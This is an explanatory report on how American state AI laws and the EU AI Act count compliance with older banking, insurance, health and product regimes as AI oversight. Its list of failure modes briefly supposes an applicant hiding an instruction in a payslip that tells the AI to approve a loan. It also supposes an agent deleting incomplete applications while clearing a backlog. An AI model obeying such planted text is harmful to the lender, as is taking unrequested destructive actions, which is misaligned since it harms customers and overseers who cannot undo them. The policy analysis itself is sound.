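# When compliance with an older regulatory regime is accepted as adequate AI oversight

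## What it means to accept one regime's compliance in place of another's

Several AI laws treat a firm as having met their duties because an older regulator already supervises it. For example, a bank may use a model to estimate a loan applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history, and refuse anyone whose probability is too high. Bank supervisors have examined such models for decades as part of model risk management, which covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern quantitative models. The current American text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators.

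Now a legislature passes an AI statute that covers the same model. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required the lender to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the model's impact every year, explain refusals and offer an appeal. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Colorado never implemented that act. A narrower successor takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the new act will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes. Under either act, the bank has two sets of duties for the same model, one enforced by the bank supervisor and the other by the state attorney general. The legislature has to decide how much the bank's existing supervision counts toward compliance with the new statute.

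### Four legal forms

Legislators usually accept one regime's compliance in place of another's in one of four ways, and commentary tends to confuse them. Cooley's *The new Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's briefing for financial institutions, calls the 2024 act's clause for banks an exemption, but the clause declared qualifying banks "in full compliance", which is legally different. The difference is hard to see while a bank's lending model works well, but becomes clearer if the model starts rejecting older applicants who would have repaid.

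Deemed compliance is a legal rule that treats a firm as meeting one duty because it meets, or is subject to, a different regime. If the rule requires a bank to meet its supervisor's standards, a bank that botches its validation loses the protection, and the attorney general can act for the older applicants. If the bank only has to be subject to those standards, it keeps the protection however badly it validates, and only the bank supervisor can act on the model itself, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to the loan. Colorado's 2024 act used the "subject to" wording for insurers. For banks, it added the condition that the supervisor's requirements be substantially equivalent to the act's.

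The "subject to" version is even weaker where the older regime consists of guidance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that American supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but will criticise it when insufficient risk management is tied to unsafe or unsound practices or to another breach of law. A lender could therefore count as compliant with an AI statute because it is subject to guidance that it can, within limits, ignore.

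The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, provides a narrower and stricter example. Under the amendment, an AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it actually fulfils those of a separate law on digital products.

Under substituted compliance, an authority compares the two regimes and, if satisfied, lets firms follow one in place of the other. The term is used in derivatives regulation, where the CFTC (2013), the American regulator, let foreign dealers follow their home rules once it had found those rules, in Schwartz's (2013) words, "sufficiently comprehensive and comparable" to its own. Such a finding can be partial. The CFTC accepted a broad range of firm-wide rules in six jurisdictions, but rules on individual transactions in only two of them. An authority might likewise tell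 our lender that its validation report replaces the AI statute's impact assessment, but that its standard refusal letter does not replace the statute's explanation and appeal. The lender would then follow the bank rules for assessment and the AI statute for explanation and appeal.

Under substituted compliance, the deferring authority keeps its power to act, though it may be slow to use it. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Releases Guidance On Registered Non-U.S. Swap Entities Using Substituted Compliance* (2025) describes the procedure. A dealer that materially breaks the home rule can face action under the corresponding American rule, but CFTC staff confer with the home regulator first. They close the inquiry if that regulator finds the dealer compliant or decides not to make a finding. In the lender's case, the attorney general would ask the bank supervisor about the older applicants and, except in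 an emergency, accept the answer, even if the supervisor declined to make a finding.

An exemption simply removes the duty, whether or not another regime covers the same ground. An exempt lender has no obligations under the AI statute, and the attorney general cannot bring a case against it under that statute, even if no bank examiner has ever looked at the model. Legislators can exempt a use as well as a type of firm. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which succeeded the 2024 act, exempts fraud prevention technology, so a bank may run an exempt fraud filter alongside a regulated credit score. A statute may also require a firm to prove that it qualifies for an exemption, as the 2024 act did.

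A presumption of conformity changes the AI authority's position least. Under this rule, following a named standard counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The lender remains subject to the AI statute and builds and documents its model to the standard. The attorney general may still bring a case about the older applicants, but has to show that the model breaks the law even though it meets the standard. European product law relies heavily on such presumptions. The Digital Omnibus directs the European Commission to request standards that would support the presumption under both the AI Act and older product laws, so that a manufacturer could do the technical work once.

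### When there is no AI law

A government can also decline to write an AI statute because it thinks existing rules are enough. Britain has taken roughly this approach. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), the country has no single AI statute across the economy and relies on its regulators and laws for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. A British lender in our example has no second set of duties for its supervision to count towards, so its current regulators apply the powers they already have.

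Relying on an older regime when no AI law exists is harder to evaluate than an exemption from an AI law, though it can look like a very large one. Legislators write an exemption into a law that lists what they require of AI systems, so anyone can see which requirements an exempt firm avoids. Without such a law, a critic must first argue what the requirements should be, and then that the bank supervisor's rules fall short of them.

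The British government itself holds this position only tentatively. A spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". British lawmakers went further that month, concluding that no country's current approach to AI is "fit for purpose", as TechRadar reported in *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Their conclusion also covers countries with AI statutes, so it does not by itself show that Britain would do better with one.

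### Reasons for deferring, and the worry

The most obvious reason to credit an older regime is to avoid duplicate paperwork. A lender's validation report and an AI impact assessment would both describe the model's purpose, data, measured performance and known limits, and making the lender write this down twice in different formats achieves little. The European Parliament and Council accept this in principle, and their regulation allows the Commission to limit an AI Act duty where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

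Business groups make the same argument in Colorado. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urges the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to make its rules work with existing compliance regimes, and objects that the draft diverges needlessly from federal and state frameworks. The Chamber represents the firms that would bear the cost of the rules. It also complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of that cost. Without one, the saving from accepting compliance with existing regimes is also unmeasured.

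Contradictory rules are a worse problem than duplicate ones. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that in October 2026 groups from technology, banking and other industries raised possible conflicts with existing law. A conflict could arise, for example, between a customer's right to learn why a bank turned them down and the bank's duty to keep its money-laundering checks confidential. Colorado's successor act addresses this with a clause that lifts the duty to disclose where disclosure would compromise such checks. A conflict of this kind calls for a specific exception like that one, and is a poor argument for accepting compliance with the whole older regime instead.

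The older regulator's expertise is a better argument for accepting compliance with its regime in place of another's. Credit examiners have seen what a recession does to a default model, while staff in an attorney general's office mostly have not. The EU cited the specific nature of the machinery sector as a reason for moving AI in machines to machinery law.

Older regimes may also have more capacity to inspect. Bank examiners visit regularly and can ask to see the model. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the attorney general could demand a lender's documents, but the lender could have up to ninety days to produce them. New regimes also take years to staff. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities. Until a new regulator has inspectors, an older one that already has them may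 well protect people better. This is probably the strongest practical argument for deference, but it supports deferring only until the new regulator is staffed.

The opposing concern is that legislators and supervisors built the older regimes to catch other failures. An examiner concerned with a bank's soundness wants to know whether a bad model could lose the bank a lot of money. A model that turns away creditworthy sixty-year-olds loses the bank some interest but is unlikely to threaten its solvency. European legislators make the same point more generally in the AI Act, which also allows duties to be limited. They write that the Act addresses risks inherent to AI systems and complements product law "without duplicating" it. The two positions are compatible if the regimes are presumed to differ and equivalence is established duty by duty.

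Deference also ties the AI statute to a regime that the legislature does not control. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues. If a state law had credited banks for following that guidance, the credit would have lost part of its basis without a vote in the state legislature. This dependence can be useful too, because agencies can revise guidance faster than legislatures can revise statutes. KPMG notes that the bank regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including the newest kinds.

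### Three kinds of AI system

How well an older regime fits depends a good deal on the kind of system it is applied to. The lender's credit model is a predictive model, which turns input data into a score, class or estimate that someone can later check against an outcome. In two or three years the lender will know who defaulted. Most of what supervisors know about validating models is based on the assumption that such a check will become possible.

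Generative AI produces open-ended text, images, code or other content. The same bank might use it to draft refusal letters or answer customers' questions. No later event proves a letter right or wrong in the way a default tests a credit score, and two quite different letters may both be acceptable.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. Regulators call this agentic AI. An agent processing an application might request payslips, query a credit bureau, update the customer's file and send an offer. Its errors can be actions, such as sending money to the wrong account, and correcting the record afterwards may not undo them.

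A lending department can use a credit-scoring model, a generative AI tool and an AI agent that receive very different scrutiny. The 2026 bank guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes the guidance's next passage, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance omits. A law that accepted "bank supervision" in general terms would therefore rely on a practice that supervisors examine for the credit score, but largely on the bank's own judgment for the agent.

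### Eight ways for a system to fail

Comparing regimes requires a list of the failure modes they are supposed to catch, meaning the particular ways a system can go wrong. The first five entries below come from Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which names five risks specific to AI. The other three cover problems that mostly begin after a system has been assessed and accepted, when its surroundings, its users or its own actions depart from what the assessment assumed.

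1. Bias: the credit model gives lower scores to one ethnic group than to others with the same repayment record.
2. Unpredictable behaviour: a customer asks the bank's chatbot the same question twice and gets opposite answers.
3. Poor robustness or accuracy: a scan reader trained on one hospital's machines misses tumours in images from another's.
4. Vulnerability to attack: an applicant hides an instruction in a payslip, invisible to people, telling the system to approve the loan.
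5. Lack of transparency: the lender cannot tell a refused applicant which facts decided the case.
6. Change after approval: a supplier updates a validated model, and the new version ranks applicants differently.
7. Use beyond the stated purpose: an employer screens job candidates with a score designed to predict loan repayment.
8. Unintended actions by agents: an agent told to clear a backlog of applications deletes the incomplete ones.

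Change after approval includes drift, a decline in a model's accuracy because the data or conditions have changed. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the software. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults can become less accurate when interest rates rise if it was fitted in years when they were low.

One event can involve several of these entries. If the hidden instruction in the payslip reaches an agent that can release funds, the bank has suffered both an attack and an unintended action, and a regime may have a rule for only one of them. Financial regulators are already facing questions about agents. After a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and similar incidents with rogue agents, Malakian (2026), in *AI regulation*, asked whose job it was to deal with the grey areas.

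## How American state AI laws credit compliance with older rules

Colorado is the best place to study these clauses because its legislature wrote one set in 2024 and a different set in 2026. The legislature repealed the first set before it took effect, and the second does not apply until January 2027, so no bank has yet had to show that it qualified for special treatment. For now, researchers can compare the two sets only by their wording and the arguments people made about it.

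### The clauses of 2024

The bank clause had the most conditions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's (2024) act, a bank or credit union was "in full compliance" if a prudential regulator, which oversees financial soundness, could examine it under published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI. Those rules had to be substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or stricter. At a minimum, they also had to require the institution to audit its AI regularly for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any discrimination its systems caused or foreseeably might cause.

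All of these conditions concern the guidance rather than the bank's conduct. A bank that skipped its audits would still have been protected if the guidance qualified, and without qualifying guidance even a careful bank would have had no protection.

The bank regulators' 2026 guidance on models probably would not have qualified, because the clause referred to "requirements" and banks may depart from guidance. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank might have combined several sources, citing fair-lending regulations for the discrimination audit and the model guidance for the rest. But the act did not designate anyone to rule on such an argument in advance. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, would have formed a view during an investigation, and a court would have made the final decision. Even the burden of proof was arguable. The act placed it on anyone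 relying on "an exemption set forth in this section", but a bank could have replied that its clause concerned compliance and was not an exemption.

Insurers got easier terms than banks, because the act treated them as fully compliant if they were subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's statutes, which prohibits unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. The act required no comparison between the two laws, presumably because the legislature had written the insurance section itself and aimed it at much the same harm. The insurance clause also covered developers of AI that insurers use, whereas the bank clause did not cover banks' suppliers. The insurance clause was not limited to insurance activities, so an insurer would have counted as compliant even when using software to screen job applicants.

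For products, the act distinguished between approval and compliance with a standard. It exempted any high-risk system that a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration, had approved, certified or cleared. A system that only complied with a federal agency's standards was exempt if those standards were substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. This distinction makes some sense, because approval usually means that officials have examined the particular product, while compliance may be no more than the developer's own assertion. But the first exemption was broader than that reasoning supports, because it also covered systems "developed" by a federal agency or by a company that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae. A lender using underwriting software that Fannie Mae had built would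 apparently have been exempt for that software, even if no agency had reviewed it.

The health clause exempted organisations from very little. It covered those subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when they provided AI-generated recommendations that were not high-risk and that needed a clinician to implement them. Most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, so the clause mainly exempted hospitals from having to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

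### Why the bank clause went

Business groups thought the bank clause was too narrow. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have extended it to banks' service providers and exempted every creditor subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The groups argued that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already oversees financial models, that federal credit law already subjects them to testing for bias, and that the models learn from curated data with a clear record of past outcomes.

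That last reason is a good one for a model that predicts loan defaults but much weaker for a chatbot or an agent. The exemption the groups proposed would have covered all of these systems, because it applied to the creditor, whatever AI it used. It would also have covered lenders that the Comptroller does not supervise, since the federal credit law applies well beyond national banks.

The state's bankers wanted a different exemption, for all firms subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The Colorado Bankers Association's *President's Message* (2025) argues that examiners check everything a bank does for discrimination, and that "it should not matter what tool we use". This is a serious argument, because an applicant refused because of their age suffers the same harm whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, and a law about outcomes should catch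 both. But the 2024 act also gave customers an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, and an examiner who finds no discrimination has not provided any of these. A firm can also be subject to a privacy law without anyone having examined its lending for bias.

The association also objected that a 2025 bill to amend the act would have required a notice for every card or current-account transaction in which a bank used AI to prevent fraud. The sponsor withdrew support and killed the bill at its hearing on 5 May 2025. The association recalls that business groups held off amending the original 2024 bill because they expected a veto, which may help explain why the bank clause was still ambiguous when it became law.

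The clause for banks was gone by March 2026. The AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the draft that led to the new act, has clauses for insurers and health organisations but none for banks. Neither the draft nor the act includes a reason for the omission.

Some of the pressure for a rewrite had little to do with banks. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named the Colorado statute, and that the federal government joined a suit by the AI company xAI to have the statute declared unconstitutional. Bowen (2026), a lawyer writing about the new act, attributes the rewrite partly to industry unease about how the 2024 act would interact with federal consumer finance law, which is closer to the banks' concerns.

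The clause is probably missing because the legislature had removed most of the duties it was meant to replace. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the new act as moving from governance programmes and impact assessments to notices, explanations, correction of data and human review. A bank examiner's work on a model overlaps considerably with an impact assessment, but very little with telling a customer how to correct a wrong income figure. A clause based on bank examination would therefore have replaced few of the new duties, and the legislature dealt separately with the remaining overlap, in credit notices.

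Consumers and banks both gained and lost. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes the bill as repealing significant portions of the 2024 act and delaying it further. Bank customers, like everyone else the act protected, lost the duty of reasonable care against discrimination and the annual impact assessment. But they can now be sure that their remaining rights apply to banks. If the industry's exemptions had passed, applicants refused a loan would have depended on bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. Cooley calls the end of the banks' exemption a new era in state AI law, but judges the overall burden substantially lighter than before. The American Fintech Council, which represents online lenders and their partner banks, supported the bill's goals but said it might need refinement.

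### What the 2026 act accepts

Section 6-1-1708 of the new act, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, again favours insurers. Those subject to section 10-3-1104.9 "are in compliance" with the AI act "in the practice of insurance". The 2024 clause was too broad, and the phrase "in the practice of insurance" corrects this. A further subsection confirms that the act still covers an insurer's hiring tools. The new clause is also narrower about suppliers, because it covers insurers' affiliates but no longer mentions independent developers of the AI that insurers buy.

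The sentence is badly worded, and "subject to the requirements" could be read as describing only the affiliates, which would make every insurer compliant automatically. That reading is unlikely because the next paragraph requires insurers that do not count as compliant to send customers the act's notice after an adverse decision, and there would be no such insurers.

If an insurer qualifies, the AI act gives its customers no notice, no right to correct data and no human review. Their position depends on the insurance commissioner. The legislature said the commissioner "may" adopt new rules on notices to consumers, so the commissioner is not required to do so.

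Health organisations now have a much larger exemption than in 2024. Except in employment decisions, the act's main duties do not apply to HIPAA-covered entities, or to contractors when they provide services to those entities. A health-care provider qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado. These organisations give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and can include it with their other notices. If a hospital uses AI to decide who gets financial assistance, it must also tell patients what role the system played, what information it used, and how to ask for corrections and human review.

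The HIPAA exemption is perhaps the weakest fit between an older regime and an AI duty in the Colorado acts. HIPAA protects the privacy and security of health information, but a clinic can keep its records secure and still use a model that wrongly gives some patients low priority. HIPAA's covered entities also include health plans, so a health insurer that denies a claim may be able to rely on this exemption even if it doesn't qualify under the insurance clause.

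The act exempts medical devices from its main duties if they are "subject to oversight" by the FDA. The 2024 act required an official action, such as clearance. The new wording requires only that the FDA have jurisdiction, so a device might qualify before the FDA has examined it, or if it belongs to a class the FDA does not review before sale.

None of these clauses protects a firm from other laws. The AI act preserves liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination law and provides that complying with the act is no defence to breaking another law.

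The AI act treats credit notices more strictly. Federal law already requires lenders to write to people they refuse, mainly to give the reasons. Under section 6-1-1704(6), that letter counts as the AI act's notice only if it "also satisfies" the act's own requirements. Cooley's summary omits this condition, so a bank relying on the summary could conclude that its existing letters are enough.

A standard federal letter is probably not enough in most cases. Within thirty days of a refusal, the lender must describe in plain language what the decision was and what part the AI played in it. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data used, and set out the customer's rights to correct data and request human review. A federal letter need not contain all this, so the lender has to add whatever is missing. The lender can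 therefore send one letter instead of two, but must still provide all the required information. The credit clause does not affect the rights to correction and review, which are in a different section.

Lenders could still argue that a short disclosure is sufficient, because the act says that a qualifying letter may include "a brief statement" that AI influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information. The working group's draft was clearer, since it required lenders to add whatever the federal notice left out. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and they may cover how the state's requirements interact with federal ones.

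Schools get something in between. Under the act, a school subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can use its existing channels for notices. It can also use its existing procedures for correction and review, as long as parents or students have a reasonable way to request them.

The legislature also dropped a defence unrelated to older regulators. Under the 2024 act, a firm that found and fixed its own violation could use this defence if it otherwise followed recognised AI risk frameworks. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reports that the rewrite removed both the defence and an exemption for businesses with fewer than fifty employees. The article describes the two main frameworks, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as alternatives. But the 2024 statute joined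 them with "and", so a firm that adopted only one might have had no defence.

The attorney general's department, which enforces the act, will have few people to check whether banks comply. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the act would require two-fifths of one full-time employee. This strengthens the case for relying on older regulators' inspectors, at least for the duties they actually examine.

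### Texas and California

Texas's 2025 AI law, House Bill 149, added a chapter on AI to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). One section prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A federally insured bank counts as complying with that section "if the institution complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations".

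Read literally, the requirement to comply with all banking laws is oddly strict. A bank that filed an unrelated report late would lose its protection against a discrimination claim. A court might well look for a narrower reading.

The clause also has little effect on lending, where one would expect it to matter most. A bank that deliberately builds a model to refuse loans to an ethnic minority breaks federal lending law. If that law counts as a banking law, the bank fails the clause's condition and the attorney general can proceed. The clause could have a large effect on hiring. A bank that deliberately used AI to reject older job applicants would break employment law, which is not banking law. It might therefore count as complying with the AI section while openly violating its purpose, though employment law would still apply. The Texas legislature avoided this problem for insurers by exempting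 them only "for purposes of providing insurance services".

The clause matters less in Texas than in Colorado because the underlying duty is so narrow. Under the Texas section, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. A bank whose model unintentionally turns away creditworthy sixty-year-olds has probably not violated the section and so does not need the clause. Texas did keep a role for voluntary frameworks. A firm that finds a violation through its own internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised one.

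California's clause applies to a different kind of firm and is the most carefully made of the three states'. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The text of the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets developers follow a federal rule instead, in several steps:

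1. The office adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to comply by following the designated document.
3. The developer counts as compliant with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it has violated California law.
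4. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the office has to revoke the designation.

Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), again misstates the text by presenting equivalence and a catastrophic-risk purpose as alternatives, when the statute requires both.

This procedure addresses two weaknesses of relying on guidance. Federal guidance does not normally bind anyone, but a developer that elects to follow a designated document becomes bound by it under state law. If a federal agency later weakens the document, the credit does not automatically continue. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer must still meet the act's other requirements. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes OpenAI as welcoming a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

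### Sorting the clauses

The clauses differ in what they apply to, what a firm must do to benefit, and whether anyone compares the older rule with the new duty.

| Clause | Attaches to | Trigger | Equivalence condition | Who judges equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, banks | The firm | Being subject to examination | Yes | Attorney general, then courts |
| Colorado 2024, insurers | The firm | Being subject to insurance law | No | Nobody |
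| Colorado 2024, federal approvals | The system | Approval or a similar event | No | Nobody |
| Colorado 2024, federal standards | The system | Complying with the standard | Yes | Attorney general, then courts |
| Colorado 2026, insurers | Insurance business | Being subject to insurance law | No | Nobody |
| Colorado 2026, health organisations | The firm, except its hiring | Being covered by HIPAA | No | Nobody |
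| Colorado 2026, medical devices | The product | Being subject to FDA oversight | No | Nobody |
| Colorado 2026, credit notices | One notice | Complying with both laws | The notice must meet the act's own terms | Attorney general, then courts |
| Texas, banks | The firm, for one section | Complying with all banking laws | No | Nobody |
| Texas, insurers | Insurance services | Being subject to insurance law | No | Nobody |
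| California, incident reports | One set of duties | Complying with a chosen federal rule | Yes | Office of Emergency Services, in advance |

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to price policies, and a hypothetical bank uses one to approve loans. Both also screen job applicants with the same purchased software. They have stopped testing their pricing and lending models for discrimination, although their regulators expect such tests. Both models now treat people over sixty worse than their records justify.

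Under Colorado's 2024 act, the insurer would have been compliant for both its pricing model and its hiring software, because the clause applied to the whole firm. Under the 2026 act, it is compliant only for the pricing model. That act lets a rejected job applicant demand an explanation and ask for human review, but it does not give these rights to a customer over sixty who gets a worse price.

The insurer's failure to test makes no difference under either act, since both require only that it be subject to insurance law. A "complies with" trigger would remove the insurer's protection, but the attorney general would then have to prove a breach of insurance law. The commissioner normally interprets that law, and the two officials might disagree about what it requires. A legislature could avoid this conflict by making the commissioner's finding decisive, but then an inattentive commissioner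 could block the case.

If the text of the guidance had proved equivalent to the 2024 act's requirements, the bank would have been as well protected as the insurer, and its hiring software would probably have been covered too. If not, the attorney general could have pursued the bank for failing to take reasonable care. The 2026 act gives the bank no such protection, but it also imposes no duty of care. The attorney general can check whether refused customers received their notices and a chance of review, but would have to use ordinary discrimination law to challenge the model's treatment of older people.

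How much the bank saves depends on when equivalence is decided. Under the 2024 act, it could have learned the answer only by being investigated. A cautious bank would have written the impact assessments anyway, so the clause would have saved it nothing. Under a procedure like California's, the bank would know in advance which duties its existing supervision covers. That procedure needs an office willing to compare the rules, and to compare them again whenever they change. The California statute allows its office to designate federal rules but does not require it to, and until the office designates one, developers there have no federal rule to elect.

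## How the EU AI Act defers to product and banking law

Compliance with older law mostly counts for a whole firm or product under the American state acts, but more often for a single duty under the EU's AI Act, so a company has to check each of the AI Act's duties separately. Three systems illustrate this: software that looks for tumours in hospital scans, a warehouse forklift whose emergency brake uses AI to detect people, and a bank's own credit-scoring model.

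All three can be high-risk AI systems, the category subject to the Act's main safety and documentation duties. The credit model qualifies because the Act names credit scoring. The scan reader and the brake qualify only if the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product before sale. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for products, so no company has yet had to rely on any of these arrangements.

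### Products under both regimes

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. The maker of the scan reader must comply with both the device regulation and the Act's high-risk duties, but it can merge much of the paperwork. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, sets out the relevant articles. Article 8(2) lets the maker put the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into procedures that device law already requires. Article 9(10) allows one risk management process for both regimes, and Article 17(3) allows one quality management system. Article 11(2) requires a single technical file.

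Merging removes no requirement, so the file must still show that the training data represent the patients the reader will be used on, that the system records its own operation and that a radiologist can override it. An authority can still check compliance with every duty in the Act. This answers the complaint about duplicate paperwork well, though much will depend on guidelines that the Commission must publish by 1 August 2027.

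Governments designate organisations called notified bodies to assess products before sale. According to recital 18 of the 2026 amendment, bodies designated under a Section A law may also assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for eighteen months after the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin. A body that wants to keep assessing scan readers will then need its own designation under the Act. If few bodies apply in time, there will be a shortage of people qualified to assess makers' merged files.

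If product law lets a maker assess its own product against official standards, recital 20 preserves that choice even when the product contains high-risk AI, so the AI may never be examined by anyone outside the company.

The Act also gives older models a long exemption from the high-risk duties. If the maker lawfully sells one scan reader of a given model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, device law could remain the main check for years, although nobody will have compared it with the Act. How long the exemption lasts will depend heavily on whether retraining a scan reader on new scans counts as a significant change.

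### Limiting a duty that product law already covers

The 2026 amendment added a stronger form of deference for Section A products. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as those duties do. The limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

Under the first condition, a stricter rule on one duty cannot make up for a weaker rule on another. Suppose device law required better evidence of accuracy than the Act does but had weaker rules on keeping logs. The Commission could then limit the Act's accuracy duty for AI that reads scans, but it could not use the accuracy evidence to excuse missing logs.

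The second condition closes a possible loophole in the first. A maker might argue that equal protection of health is enough, because the first condition is worded "health, safety or fundamental rights". On that reading, a rule on average accuracy could be sufficient even if the scan reader missed more tumours in one ethnic group than in others. But using such a rule to limit the Act's duty to look for bias would presumably reduce overall protection, and so fail the second condition.

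The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power the legislators have given it. These must specify the AI systems, the duties, the conditions and the extent of each limitation. Early summaries of the deal mentioned implementing acts, but the final text provides for delegated acts. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend to six. Parliament has no such veto over implementing acts. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft.

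The Commission cannot set aside every duty under the article, which does not mention Article 26, on organisations that use AI, or Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents. Whatever the Commission concludes about device law, the maker will have to monitor how the scan reader performs in hospitals, and the hospital will have to assign competent people to oversee it. This limit is sensible, because comparing approval rules reveals little about failures that begin after approval.

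Where a device rule replaces an AI Act duty, the delegated acts will also have to settle whether a manufacturer that breaks the device rule has broken the AI Act too. Colorado and Texas faced the same choice between "subject to" and "complies with". Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify conditions but leaves their content open.

The deadline is also awkward because the Commission has to judge equivalence a year before the product duties apply, while the Act's technical standards are running late and the device regulations are under revision. It will have to compare legal texts because it will have no record of how the Act's duties work in practice.

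### Cybersecurity

Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule. According to recital 19, legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

The recital also limits the credit to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. This limit matters because Article 15(5) of the AI Act deals with attacks that ordinary product security may not stop, such as poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. A manufacturer whose declaration covers only passwords and software updates should get no credit for resisting poisoned data. But the manufacturer writes the declaration, so an authority has to read it closely to notice what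 it leaves out.

The credit does not extend to accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also requires. It also does not apply to the scan reader, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices. Article 42(2) offers more limited credit, giving a system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme only a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the certificate covers the requirements.

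### Machinery's move to Section B

Section B of Annex I covers products such as cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment and drones. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. The exceptions are the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing and the closing articles, several of which amend other laws. Makers must instead follow the law for their sector, which is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements "in due course" (recital 27).

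That promise is weak for most of Section B. Officials writing new rules on AI safety components in cars or aircraft must take the Act's requirements into account, but they need not copy them and have no deadline for writing the rules. Machinery joined Section B in July 2026 on firmer terms.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give an example of what is at stake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and the forklift's AI fails to recognise a person and never engages the brake. Nothing warns the driver, and no record exists from which a safety representative could work out the cause. If the brake meets the conditions for high-risk AI, the rules for it change in these steps:

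1. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A. The maker was due to meet the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2027.
2. On 27 July 2026, machinery moved to Section B. The maker now answers to machinery law, meaning a 2006 directive and then the 2023 regulation that replaces it.
3. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation through delegated acts. They have to reflect the Act's technical requirements, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Parliament or the Council can object within two months, which either can extend to four.
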